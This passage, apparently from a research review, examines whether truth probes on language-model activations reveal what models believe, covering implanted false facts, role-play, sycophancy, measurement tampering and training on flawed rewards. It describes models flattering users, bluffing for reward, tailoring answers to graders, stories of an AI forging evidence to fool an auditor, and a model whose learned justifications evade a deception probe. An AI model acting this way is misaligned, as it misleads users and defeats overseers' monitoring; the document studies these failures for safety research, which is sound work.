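| The model's verdict on its answer | right answers the model rejects and wrong ones it endorses |
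| How probable the model finds the answer | questions on which the model prefers a wrong answer |
| The wording | false answers phrased in the style of true ones |
| What the rater believes | questions the rater gets wrong, with labels from a better source |

The probe should rank answers by truth on these cases without being trained on the same questions. If its score falls below 0.5, it detects something related to the truth but not the truth itself, and the model may still represent the truth elsewhere.

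A paper should also compare its probe with predictions from the answer's text or from the output margin. If it compares two models or two prompts, it should report results for a frozen probe as well as refitted ones. If it trains a probe on plain statements and applies it to chat, it should check that the probe still works in chat. The study of role-playing made this check, and its truth probe still ranked true statements above false ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on two models.

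Testing a probe on other tokens can also help show whether it reads what the model knows. In experiments on 16 models, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several probes did moderately well on a statement's last token but much worse when they read all its tokens, and took this as a sign that the probes relied on imperfect proxies for truth.

Researchers who shift a model's activations to show that it acted on its knowledge should compare the effect with that of shifts in random directions. They should also include questions on which the model prefers a wrong answer, because a direction that only strengthens preferences would make the model's answers to those questions worse.

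The hardest check is whether a probe is tracking what human raters believe, because the labels have to come from someone who knows more than the raters. Researchers can arrange this by withholding facts from the raters. If a model knew more than any available expert, nobody could supply the labels.

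## Can training change what the model represents as true?

Training can close a knowledge-output gap in two ways. It can teach the model to state the truth it represents, or it can change the representation until it matches the false answer. Both leave a gap of zero, as these invented AUROCs show:

| | Probe of the activations | Model's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
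| After the model learns to state what it represents | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| After the model comes to represent falsehoods as true | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The model in the last row is honest but often wrong, and no probe can recover a truth that its activations no longer contain.

We can't tell from ratings alone whether a model is misreporting what it believes or has a false belief. An engineer who misses a leap-year bug will reward the model for calling the code correct, whether the model represents the bug or has come to represent the code as correct.

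If a gap between what the model represents and what it says persists through training, that is partly good news, because the model still represents the truth and someone may be able to read it out. If the gap disappears, the model may have become honest or may no longer represent the truth. Telling which has happened requires labels from someone who knows the right answers.

### Implanted facts

Researchers can deliberately change a model's beliefs. *Believe It or Not* measures how deeply a model accepts an invented fact, mostly using a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers tried two main ways of implanting them. They either argued for the fact in a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the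 user's message) or used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method behind the grader experiments on o3, to train the model on 40,000 invented documents and as many ordinary web pages.

Prompting and training on documents both made models act on most of the false facts. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should build that temperature into the software for a smart oven. When the researchers told the models that they had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what they actually believed, prompted models often went back to the true fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept the false one. Letting a document-trained model reason for longer made almost no difference.

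Standard truth probes, fitted on ordinary true and false statements, did not detect this distinction. For both methods, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except when the claim was absurd. Someone relying on such a probe would have found no gap between what a prompted model said and what it represented as true, even though the model gave up the claim under pressure.

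The researchers then looked for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They used a smaller Llama model, with 20 implanted falsehoods, 20 implanted truths and 20 facts they had left alone. They fitted a probe on all but one of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. They included the implanted truths so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting that a claim came from invented documents.

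| How the researchers implanted the falsehood | Standard truth probe | Stricter probe | Model under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | usually classifies it as true | recognises it as false | often abandons it |
| Documents, plausible claim | classifies it as true | usually cannot tell it from a truth | mostly keeps it |
| Documents, absurd claim | classifies it as true less often | recognises it as false | defends it less reliably |

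The stricter probe failed on every document-trained claim about events after the model's training data ended, and on three of the five about earlier events. For these claims, the model's internal representation seems to have shifted to match the falsehood, at least as far as a linear probe can show. The claims about later events are a weak test, though, because the model had no earlier belief for the documents to change.

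Where the stricter probe succeeded, the model may still have believed the claim. The researchers found that one such probe responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a statement seemed. The invented documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have picked up on the documents' style.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any fact that researchers place in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about invented facts, each document preceded by the fact it described, and tested it on facts it had not seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed the new fact without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

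Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's intermediate activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt. In the fine-tuned model, they were about as rare as for true facts. They had built the translation tool on the original model, so fine-tuning might have made the tool less accurate. But it still detected these terms in models fine-tuned on a different falsehood, which makes that explanation less likely. The fine-tuned model also gave way to pushback more often than models trained on documents about a single fact, so its beliefs were shallower than this readout suggests.

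Both studies used a much stronger intervention than training on ratings. A rater only scores answers and never supplies thousands of texts arguing for a false claim. The experiments show that training can change what a model represents as true, but they give little evidence about whether ordinary training does.

### Playing a character

A model role-playing a historical figure states many falsehoods, even though no one has tried to change its beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests 15 such personas, including Charles Darwin, whose contemporaries believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. For each persona, the researchers collected false statements the person would have believed and false statements on similar topics the person would have rejected.

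They converted each probe score s to a scale that runs from the model's false region to its true region:

position = (s − F) / (T − F)

F is the model's average score for known false statements, and T is its average for known true ones. A position of 0 is typical of a false statement, and 1 of a true one.

After Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on answers written in character, falsehoods that the persona would have believed scored 0.43, while true statements that the persona would also have accepted scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the score of these falsehoods by only 0.05, so most of the 0.43 came from the plausibility the model already assigned them. On a smaller Qwen model, the falsehoods scored 0.36 after a rise of 0.04.

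The researchers compared this with two other kinds of fine-tuning. Open Character Training teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of a character, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. To test commitment, they wrote a false claim into the model's own reply and challenged it by mentioning that many experts disagree. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

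| Fine-tuning | Rise towards the true region | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two concern a persona's outdated beliefs. In the last row, the rise is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them, but the two percentages cover a wider range of falsehoods.

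In ordinary role-play, the model asserted that the aether exists but continued to represent the claim much as it had before. It usually retracted the claim when challenged, often while staying in character. This supports the optimistic view, since a model can become very good at saying false things while still representing them as false.

Character training is a harder case. Modern truths that the persona's era had rejected also scored lower after this training, but only on a probe refitted to the trained model, not on the original model's probe. The truth direction had rotated a long way. The cosine between the old and new directions (1 if identical, 0 if at right angles) averaged 0.40, compared with 0.82 after fine-tuning on answers in character. The models' behaviour was consistent with the refitted probe, as the character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more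 often than the original.

The emergent misalignment result is the most worrying because training on medical advice, not history, changed how the models represented statements about atrocities. Their representations of neutral statements hardly changed. Some of the affected statements praise a person, which expresses a value as much as a fact, so the shift may reflect a change in what the models represent as good as well as in what they represent as true.

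### Liars and believers

If a model comes to see its bad behaviour as justified, a probe for lying may not detect it. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, compared two versions of a small model that both learned to give hostile replies to one kind of harmless question. One version learned only the replies, while the other also learned to give reasons why hostility would protect the user.

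The two behaved almost identically, but a probe for deceptive intent flagged the version without reasons 96–100% of the time. It flagged the version with reasons 21–67% of the time, depending on the layers it used. The same probe flagged the untouched original model 33–83% of the time, so it could not tell the version with reasons from an ordinary model. Those flag rates are therefore compatible with Haralambiev's description of that version as evading detection almost entirely.

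The experiment used small models and one invented task. The trained belief, that hostility is kind, is a judgement with no agreed truth value, so the result may not carry over to plain facts. It also does not establish that the second model believed its reasons, because learning to write a justification before each reply changes the text the model processes, and that alone could change its activations.

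Haralambiev also argues that detection can be provably impossible. If the rule that determines when a model misbehaves is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, no efficient program can predict from the question alone when the model will misbehave. This argument probably doesn't extend to probes, because the model's weights must contain the key. A model that replies differently to some questions must also have different activations for them by its last layers, which a probe could read.

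### Shifts within a conversation

What a probe finds can also change while the weights stay the same. At Google DeepMind, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe on yes-or-no questions with known answers and followed its scores through several long conversations, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They summarised the scores with a margin:

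margin = sum over questions of [score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer]

If the probe gives the right answer to a question a score of 2 and the wrong one −1, that question adds 3 to the total. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it adds −2. A negative total means that the probe now scores the wrong answers, on the whole, as more true than the right ones.

They first told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers. The margin on simple science questions turned negative, probably because the probe had been following the answer the model was supposed to give. They then added opposite-day examples to the fitting data, which made the probe robust to that trick.

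The improved probe still reversed in conversations where the model had taken on an unusual role. In one, the model spoke of the spiritual power of chakras and went on to call itself a god. The probe's margin turned negative for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. On the chakra questions, both the answers and the representation had turned false, so comparing them would have shown no gap.

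Lampinen and colleagues interpret the shift as role-play rather than a change in what the model believes. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readout switched to match each speaker's side. Conversations written by other models had much the same effect as the model's own, and clearly fictional stories had much less. The truth is presumably still in the weights, and a fresh conversation would bring it back. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-weight one, which suggests that it might grow with scale, but they tested only a few conversations.

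These results seem to conflict with the role-playing study, in which a system prompt describing a historical figure barely changed the truth representation. The difference may be that a prompt introducing a character from the past is plainly pretence, as a fictional story is, while the chakra conversation presents the claims as the model's own. The persuasive prompts in *Believe It or Not* also presented their claims as fact, and they too changed what a standard probe found.

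A short exchange can be enough to make a probe less reliable. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted probes on models' first answers to trivia questions, froze them, and tracked their scores after the user sent another message. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 answers that were wrong at first and still wrong when the user asked again, yet the probe's estimate that they were correct rose by 0.38 on average.

Much of that rise could be an artefact, because the probe had been fitted on these questions and had nearly memorised which answers were wrong, so those answers' scores started close to zero and could hardly fall. Tran refitted the probe on other questions, and the rise was still 0.32. On this model, the probe seems to follow the answer the model keeps. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise of the same kind, but the pattern did not hold on new questions for the other four models Tran tested this way.

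When the user insisted on a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while the model's P(True) score stayed at about 0.85. The output was therefore a better guide than the probe here. Unlike in the role-play cases, the model may not have represented the truth in most of the 81 errors, since starting a new conversation corrected none of them.

### Ordinary training

Developers seldom try to implant a falsehood, so the more common question is how their usual training affects a model's representation of truth. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Probes fitted on the pretrained model still separated true from false statements in the post-trained versions, which suggests that the truth direction had largely stayed in place. The test used plain statements, about which raters are unlikely to be wrong.

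Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a smaller Qwen model through reinforcement learning on maths problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation vector into a few active features out of thousands. They fitted a single autoencoder on activations from the whole run, because separate ones for each stage would give features that do not match, and tracked the same features across 13 checkpoints.

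The features changed gradually and mostly near the output. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Only about ten features changed much, and those that grew stronger mainly marked formatting, such as step breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding their directions to the original model's activations raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2% under a strict grader, which requires the right answer in the right format. The model after reinforcement learning scored 17.5%.

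Training also seems to have brought out solutions that the model could already reach. Du and colleagues found 29 problems that a related maths model newly solved after reinforcement learning, but the original model had solved each of them at least once when given 64 attempts. Longer training improved the reasoning somewhat. None of this suggests that reinforcement learning rewrites what a model represents as true. However, Du and colleagues did not look at truth directions, and they rewarded correct answers, so the model had no rater's mistakes to learn.

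Even a small drift can spoil a probe fitted earlier. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four safety-related properties, such as whether a prompt is harmful, and tested them after the models had changed. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, compared with about 2% for compressing the weights to save memory. Probes refitted on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. Duan did not test truth probes or reinforcement learning, but the warning probably applies to them too. A frozen probe's failure after training is not evidence that the model has stopped representing the truth, and neither was the below-chance probe score in the secret-bit game of *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

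The change most relevant to the pessimist concerns sycophancy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares pretrained Llama and Qwen models with their chat versions. In the chat models, probes fitted on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies barely better than chance. In the pretrained Llama models, probes transferred much better between sycophancy and other kinds of truth, so later training had separated the representation of sycophantic lies from that of ordinary falsehoods.

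The chat models still represented when they were being sycophantic, so their representation of the truth had not vanished. But a probe fitted on plain facts would tend to miss sycophancy, the case the pessimist cares about most, so researchers would need labelled examples of it. The comparison covers the whole second stage of training, so it can't show how much of the change came from ratings.

None of these studies of ordinary training based the reward on a probe's output. Optimising a model against a measure of its beliefs, such as a probe, can make that measure unreliable. Sutradhar and Roger warn of this for their own belief score.

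## What observations would tell the two readings apart?

The two readings answer different questions. The optimist claims that people can read the truth from a model's activations, and the pessimist claims that the model's answers have begun to follow what its raters accept. Either claim can be true without the other, so there are four possible cases:

| | Answers do not follow the rater | Answers follow the rater |
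|---|---|---|
| People can read the truth | Errors come from copying or failed recall, and a probe can correct them. Only the optimistic reading holds. | The model tells raters what they will accept, and a probe can catch it. Both readings hold. |
| People cannot read the truth | The model is ignorant or mistaken, or nobody can decode what it knows. Neither reading holds. | The model tells raters what they will accept, and no probe shows it. Only the pessimistic reading holds. |

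A probe counts as reading the truth only if it can find the right answers to questions that the rater gets wrong, without labels for those questions. Otherwise it helps only where people already know the answer.

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic problem, so it belongs at the top left. The late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on its grader, which puts it on the right, but its row is unknown because Højmark and colleagues measured only its behaviour.

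A knowledge-output gap suggests that a model belongs in the top row, though this is uncertain because researchers usually measure the gap with a probe fitted on labelled questions of the same kind. The gap is almost no help in choosing the column, since copied myths and failures of recall also produce gaps.

Bayes' rule shows how little the gap should change anyone's mind:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation if answers follow the rater) / P(observation if they do not)

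The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 0.25, that a model's answers follow its rater. They then learn that a probe is more accurate than the model's answers. Later, researchers change what the model believes about its rater and check whether its answer changes while the truth probe's score stays the same.

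| Observation | Probability if answers follow the rater | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability that they follow the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe beats the answers | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 23% |
| The answer then changes and the truth readout does not | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 81% |
| That pattern does not appear | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 9% |

The last two rows are alternatives, and both apply to models that already show a gap. With these numbers, finding the gap changes the probability by three points, while the experiment on the rater could change it by 58.

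Five tests could provide stronger evidence than the gap. Two of them, scoring a probe on the rater's mistakes and tracking how hard the truth is to read, mostly help determine the row, and the other three mostly help determine the column.

### Score the probe where the rater is wrong

For the engineer who labels code and always misses leap-year bugs, researchers would fit a truth probe on code that has no leap-year bugs and that the engineer labelled correctly. They would then test the probe on correct code and on code with leap-year bugs, using labels from someone who ran the programs.

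The engineer accepts everything in the test set, so a probe that follows the engineer's opinion cannot separate the two groups and should have an AUROC of about 0.5. A probe that follows the truth should score much higher. If a rater made mistakes in both directions and the test set contained only those mistakes, a probe that followed the rater would score below 0.5.

A poor score counts against the optimist only if the model represents the correct answers to the test questions. It may not, which is the "absent" regime of Villuri and colleagues. Researchers can check by training a second probe on correctly labeled test questions and using its held-out score as a ceiling. Burns's confidence test would not help, because the engineer feels sure.

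Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues came close to running this experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), using automatic measurements instead of a rater. Each of their four datasets has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where all the measurements sometimes look good even though the outcome is bad. On the untrusted part, their methods could use the measurements but not the true labels.

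One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. A list starts with a diamond in it, a "protector" and a "robber" run code that changes the list, and three print statements check the contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In one program the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the other two properties, so all three checks pass. Roger and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a program that kept its diamond above one that only appears to have kept it.

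The researchers trained a model with 350 million weights to predict the measurements, then fitted probes on its activations. One probe learned to spot programs whose measurements disagreed, a sign of botched tampering, and scored 0.93. Another learned to tell trusted from untrusted programs among those that passed every check, and scored 0.91. The paper is inconsistent about whether these scores are close to that of a probe fitted on true labels.

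A second dataset consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI that must reach a profit target. In some, the AI plans to fool the auditor, for example with a forged bank website. When Roger and colleagues fitted probes on the trusted stories alone, the probes ranked honest profits below faked ones, with scores well under 0.5. A probe fitted with true labels was nearly perfect, so the model did represent the truth in a simple form, but training on the easy, trusted stories did not find it.

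Roger and colleagues also made a version in which each story states whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. The probe for inconsistent measurements failed on this version. They think such a probe may learn whether the overseer would find evidence instead of whether tampering happened, which would make the probe itself a kind of human simulator.

The models in these experiments had learned to predict measurements, and the researchers had written or prompted the tampering. No model was trying to evade detection. On the most realistic dataset, where the task was to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct, none of the more elaborate methods clearly beat the simplest ones.

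Other researchers have fitted probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, which is a weaker version of the test because people do not necessarily get the hard questions wrong. Mallen and colleagues' best probe recovered most of the gap this way on the quirky models. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, had less success with ordinary chat models of 2 to 9 billion weights. They used statements that draw on the same knowledge but need more steps to check:

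| Statement | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | recall one fact |
| Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | recall two facts |
| Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | recall five facts and count |

On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted on the two-city statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city ones. A probe fitted on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the truth was partly readable, but the probe fitted on the easier statements largely missed it. A two-city statement can be judged by checking both facts, without counting. The problem began with lists of three cities.

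The arithmetic results were similar. A probe fitted on two-step sums stayed below 0.65 on three-step sums. But with one of the prompts, even a probe fitted on three-step sums reached only 0.59, so the model may not have worked out the answers. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that length matters.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes failed to transfer to tasks markedly different from the one they were fitted on, and combining several probes did not fix this. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, by contrast, reports reasonable generalisation from limited supervision. But according to Poulis and colleagues, its probes transferred well to logical variations of a statement and less well to general knowledge questions.

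The optimistic reading has not yet passed this test, but these failures are not evidence for the pessimistic one either, because a probe that fails on longer lists may have found the wrong direction. The full test requires the mistakes of real raters, which none of these studies used.

### Change the rater and hold the facts fixed

Højmark and colleagues' method of training two copies of a model on opposite documents would work here with small changes. One copy reads that graders accept spicy food as the cause of ulcers, and the other reads that graders accept only bacteria. The researchers then ask both copies about ulcers and apply the same truth probe to each. The four possible results are:

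| Answer | Truth readout | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| changes | stays | The model answers for its rater, and its own view is readable. Both readings hold. |
| changes | changes | The documents changed the model's own view, or the probe follows the rater. |
| stays | stays | The rater's view does not determine the answer. |
| stays | changes | The probe follows something the model does not use for this answer. |

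The second row is the main danger. The experiments with implanted facts showed that documents can change what a model seems to believe, so documents saying that graders blame spicy food for ulcers could also teach the model that spicy food causes them. To test for this, researchers could train a third copy on documents that attribute the mistaken belief to an unrelated group. If that copy's answer changes too, the documents are teaching the claim and not just the graders' opinion of it. Researchers should also refit the probe on each copy and report the results, because fine-tuning can move the truth direction.

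*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, covers half of this test. It varies the description of the rater but measures only answers. In one experiment, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B single-digit sums with a user's proposed answer, and the model had to say whether the user was correct. About half of the proposed answers were wrong. The reward depended on a number s that represents how easily the rater is fooled:

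| The model replies | The user's answer is right | The user's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You are correct | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| You are incorrect | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a user claims that 3 + 4 = 8. Disagreeing earns 1 and agreeing earns s, so flattery pays better whenever s is above 1. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. The researchers then tested the model at a level of 0%, which it had never seen. They compared it with models that had trained on the same rewards with no label or with a random one, using nine runs of each kind:

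| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Rewards without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Rewards with random labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Rewards with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first column appears to give a share of all problems, because the original model's two figures add up to 100%. If so, the original model accepted nearly every wrong answer. The averages for correct labels combine six runs in which the model learned to follow the label with three in which it remained about as sycophantic as it had been at the start.

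Given the same sums, a single model's error rate rose as the label described a more gullible rater. But the researchers had trained it to do this, so the result shows that a model can learn to answer for a described rater, not that ordinary training teaches it to. The step to 0% was also small, since honesty already earned more reward than flattery at every level between 33% and 67%.

In a second experiment, on political balance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on slanted answers, each labelled with the slant of its supposed evaluator. They then asked the model for answers suited to an unbiased evaluator. An AI judge rated 64.8% of these answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the damage from the slanted data.

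Adding a truth probe to the arithmetic experiment would be easy. A 7-billion-weight model can presumably add single digits, and the probe could check whether it represents the user's answer as wrong at every suggestibility level. If the probe's score stayed the same while the model's answers changed, the model would belong in the top right of the first table.

Researchers who study sycophancy have done something like this with users. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), they asked the same question with and without a user's opinion and decoded each layer's activations into probabilities for the possible answers. They also copied activations from one run into the other at the layer where the two runs differed most, either to suppress sycophancy or to induce it. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), researchers followed a similar quantity through a model's written reasoning:

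lean = score of the unbiased answer − score of the sycophantic answer

A positive number means that the model currently leans towards the unbiased answer. This shows when the model switches answers, but it measures the answer the model is about to give. Near the last layer, the number has to agree with whatever the model writes, so a truth probe would still be needed to show whether the model represented the other answer as true.

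### Track what it costs to read the truth

The optimist claims that the truth is easy to read from the model's activations, so researchers should be able to measure the difficulty in at least three ways. They can count the labelled examples a probe needs to reach a given AUROC, record how deep in the network they have to look, and compare the probe's AUROC with the output margin's. The difference between the two AUROCs shows how much a person loses without access to the activations.

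Researchers would measure all three at many checkpoints of one model and across models of different sizes. If the optimist is right, all three should stay low or fall as models become more capable. The pessimist would expect them to rise during training on ratings, mainly on questions where raters make mistakes.

The little evidence on model size favours the optimist. In Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, the probe's lead over the margin nearly vanished in the larger models. On the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues found that models with 70 to 410 million weights and little training on code predicted the measurements less well than their code model did. Even a probe fitted with true labels did much worse on these models. All the models in both studies are small by current standards.

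Several things besides honesty can affect how easily a probe reads the truth from a model. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe fitted on plain statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, though, it labelled nearly all negated statements wrongly. At layer 7, a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while one that ignores "not" explained about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the second explained more. The first layer at which a probe works on plain statements is therefore a poor measure of depth. A better measure is the first layer at which a single probe works on both plain and negated statements.

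The type of question matters too, because truth became readable much later in the network for arithmetic and counting than for single facts. The prompt also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without it. This complicates comparisons across training, because pretrained models and chat models usually need different prompts. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, so a probe may need more labels on them for purely statistical reasons.

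Existing studies each measure one or two of these quantities, at one stage of training or for a few model sizes. The pessimist's prediction is about questions that raters get wrong. Testing it would require asking the model the same questions at a series of checkpoints from the rating stage of training.

### Find the signal for what the rater will accept

A human simulator must represent what its rater will accept. If it represents this separately from the truth, researchers may be able to find both signals and change one of them. They would need statements covering every combination of true or false and accepted or rejected. They would fit one probe to the truth and another to the rater's verdict, both on the whole mixture, as in Jayabahu's mixed probe, so that neither probe could use one label as a proxy for the other. They would then shift the model's activations along the second probe's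 direction while it answers.

The pessimist predicts that the answer will move towards what the rater accepts while the truth readout stays the same. If the model's false answers come from copied text or failed recall, pushing along this direction should have little more effect than a random push. The result the pessimist predicts would not refute the optimist, since people could still read the truth and would also know which signal to suppress.

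The two directions may overlap, and this can produce a misleading result. The truth probe's score z is a weighted sum of the activations x, written θ · x, where θ is the list of the probe's weights. Adding α times the acceptance direction a gives

z′ = θ · x + α (θ · a)

If θ and a both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 between them, a push of α = 10 along a raises the probe's score z by 2. That can move the probe's probability from 0.5 to 0.88 even if what the model represents as true has not changed. Researchers can remove the overlap by pushing along a − (θ · a)θ instead. But that push cannot change the score at that layer, whatever its effect on the model, so they have to probe for truth at a later layer.

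Work on sycophancy comes closest to this test, and its results conflict. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 3 along a truth direction made its answers more accurate, but the model still gave up correct answers about as often when a user pushed back. Steering along a sycophancy direction made it give up far fewer correct answers and barely affected its accuracy. The two directions were only weakly correlated.

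*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports separate directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with one who is right. In a test on Qwen3-30B with questions from TruthfulQA, 49.8% of the model's outputs agreed with a user's misinformation before steering. Steering along the first direction changed this kind of agreement moderately and left justified agreement almost unchanged.

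Other attempts failed to find anything so specific. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), the steering direction overlapped almost equally with the activations for sycophantic and for factual agreement (a ratio of 0.94), so it could not easily target one without the other. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a negative result and treats being able to decode a direction as a precondition for steering with it. It also cites work in which steering a model towards a doubtful or scrutinising persona reduced sycophancy 68–98% as much as steering with a direction built for the purpose. A reduction in sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the model's representation of what a person will accept.

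In most of this work, the person is a user who states an opinion. A complete test would use a rater whose opinion the model has to infer, and would record the truth readout alongside the answer.

### Compare models before and after training on ratings

If training on ratings causes the gap between what a model represents and what it says, the gap should widen during that training. The pessimist expects the answers to drift towards the raters' mistakes while the probe's score holds steady or falls. The optimist expects a probe fitted before that training to keep working, whatever happens to the answers. If the gap is just as wide before the training, that would suggest copying or failed recall.

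The comparison needs more than two versions of the model. Between pretraining and ratings, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, which they call supervised fine-tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage in three families of models whose developers have released the intermediate checkpoints. On one of their three benchmarks, a user challenges a correct answer about maths or medicine, and the score is how often the model switches to a wrong one:

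| Model | Pretrained | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Across all nine combinations of model and benchmark, it raised sycophancy in four, by 4.2 points on average. On a benchmark of political and philosophical opinions, SmolLM3's score rose from 71.4% after pretraining to 91.8% after imitation training, and preference training did not raise it further. A researcher who compared only the pretrained and finished models would have attributed the whole rise to preference training.

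Preference training may still be partly responsible for models agreeing with users. Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions 7 points more often after preference training, and OLMo 3 did so 12 points more often after a later stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. If chatbots wrote some of the examples for the imitation stage, the ratings used to train those chatbots may also have influenced the models. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with a user but did not check whether the model represented the user's claim as false.

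*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares representations at the same three stages, and its results favour the optimist, though only on plain facts. The truth direction was highly similar in a pretrained Llama model, a version trained only to imitate examples and the finished chat model, while the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed. The researchers also copied activations for simple facts from one version into another. Activations from the pretrained model nearly always worked in the later versions, but the reverse often failed. Later training therefore seems to have kept the old representations and added new ones.

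Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, combined both halves, a flawed reward and a probe. They gave a 3-billion-weight Qwen model logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. A program checked the model's work. It paid r for the answer "underivable" with a valid list of everything that does follow, and b for the answer "derivable" without a valid proof. On an underivable puzzle, "derivable" is a bluff that always pays. An honest attempt pays only if the list is right, which happens with probability p, so honesty pays better when

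p × r / b > 1

Before this training, the model's lists were right 77% of the time on the easier puzzles, so r had to be more than 1 / 0.77 ≈ 1.3 times b. Honesty counted as collapsed if the model ended a run giving the honest answer on at most 20% of the relevant questions. Across seven set-ups, including puzzles, code and school maths, this happened in no run that started above the threshold. It happened in most runs that started below it, but some near the threshold recovered because the model got better at writing valid lists before bluffing took over.

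When honesty collapsed on the easier puzzles, a linear probe that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted before the training still read the truth. This fits both the pessimist's fear that a flawed reward can separate a model's answers from what it represents and the optimist's hope that the truth will remain readable. It is less clear that the model was tailoring its answers to its checker. Saying "derivable" to everything requires no information about a checker, so indifference would explain the result equally well. Changing what the model believes about the checker would help decide between these explanations, and comparing the probe with the output margin would show whether a corrected threshold could recover the honest answers.

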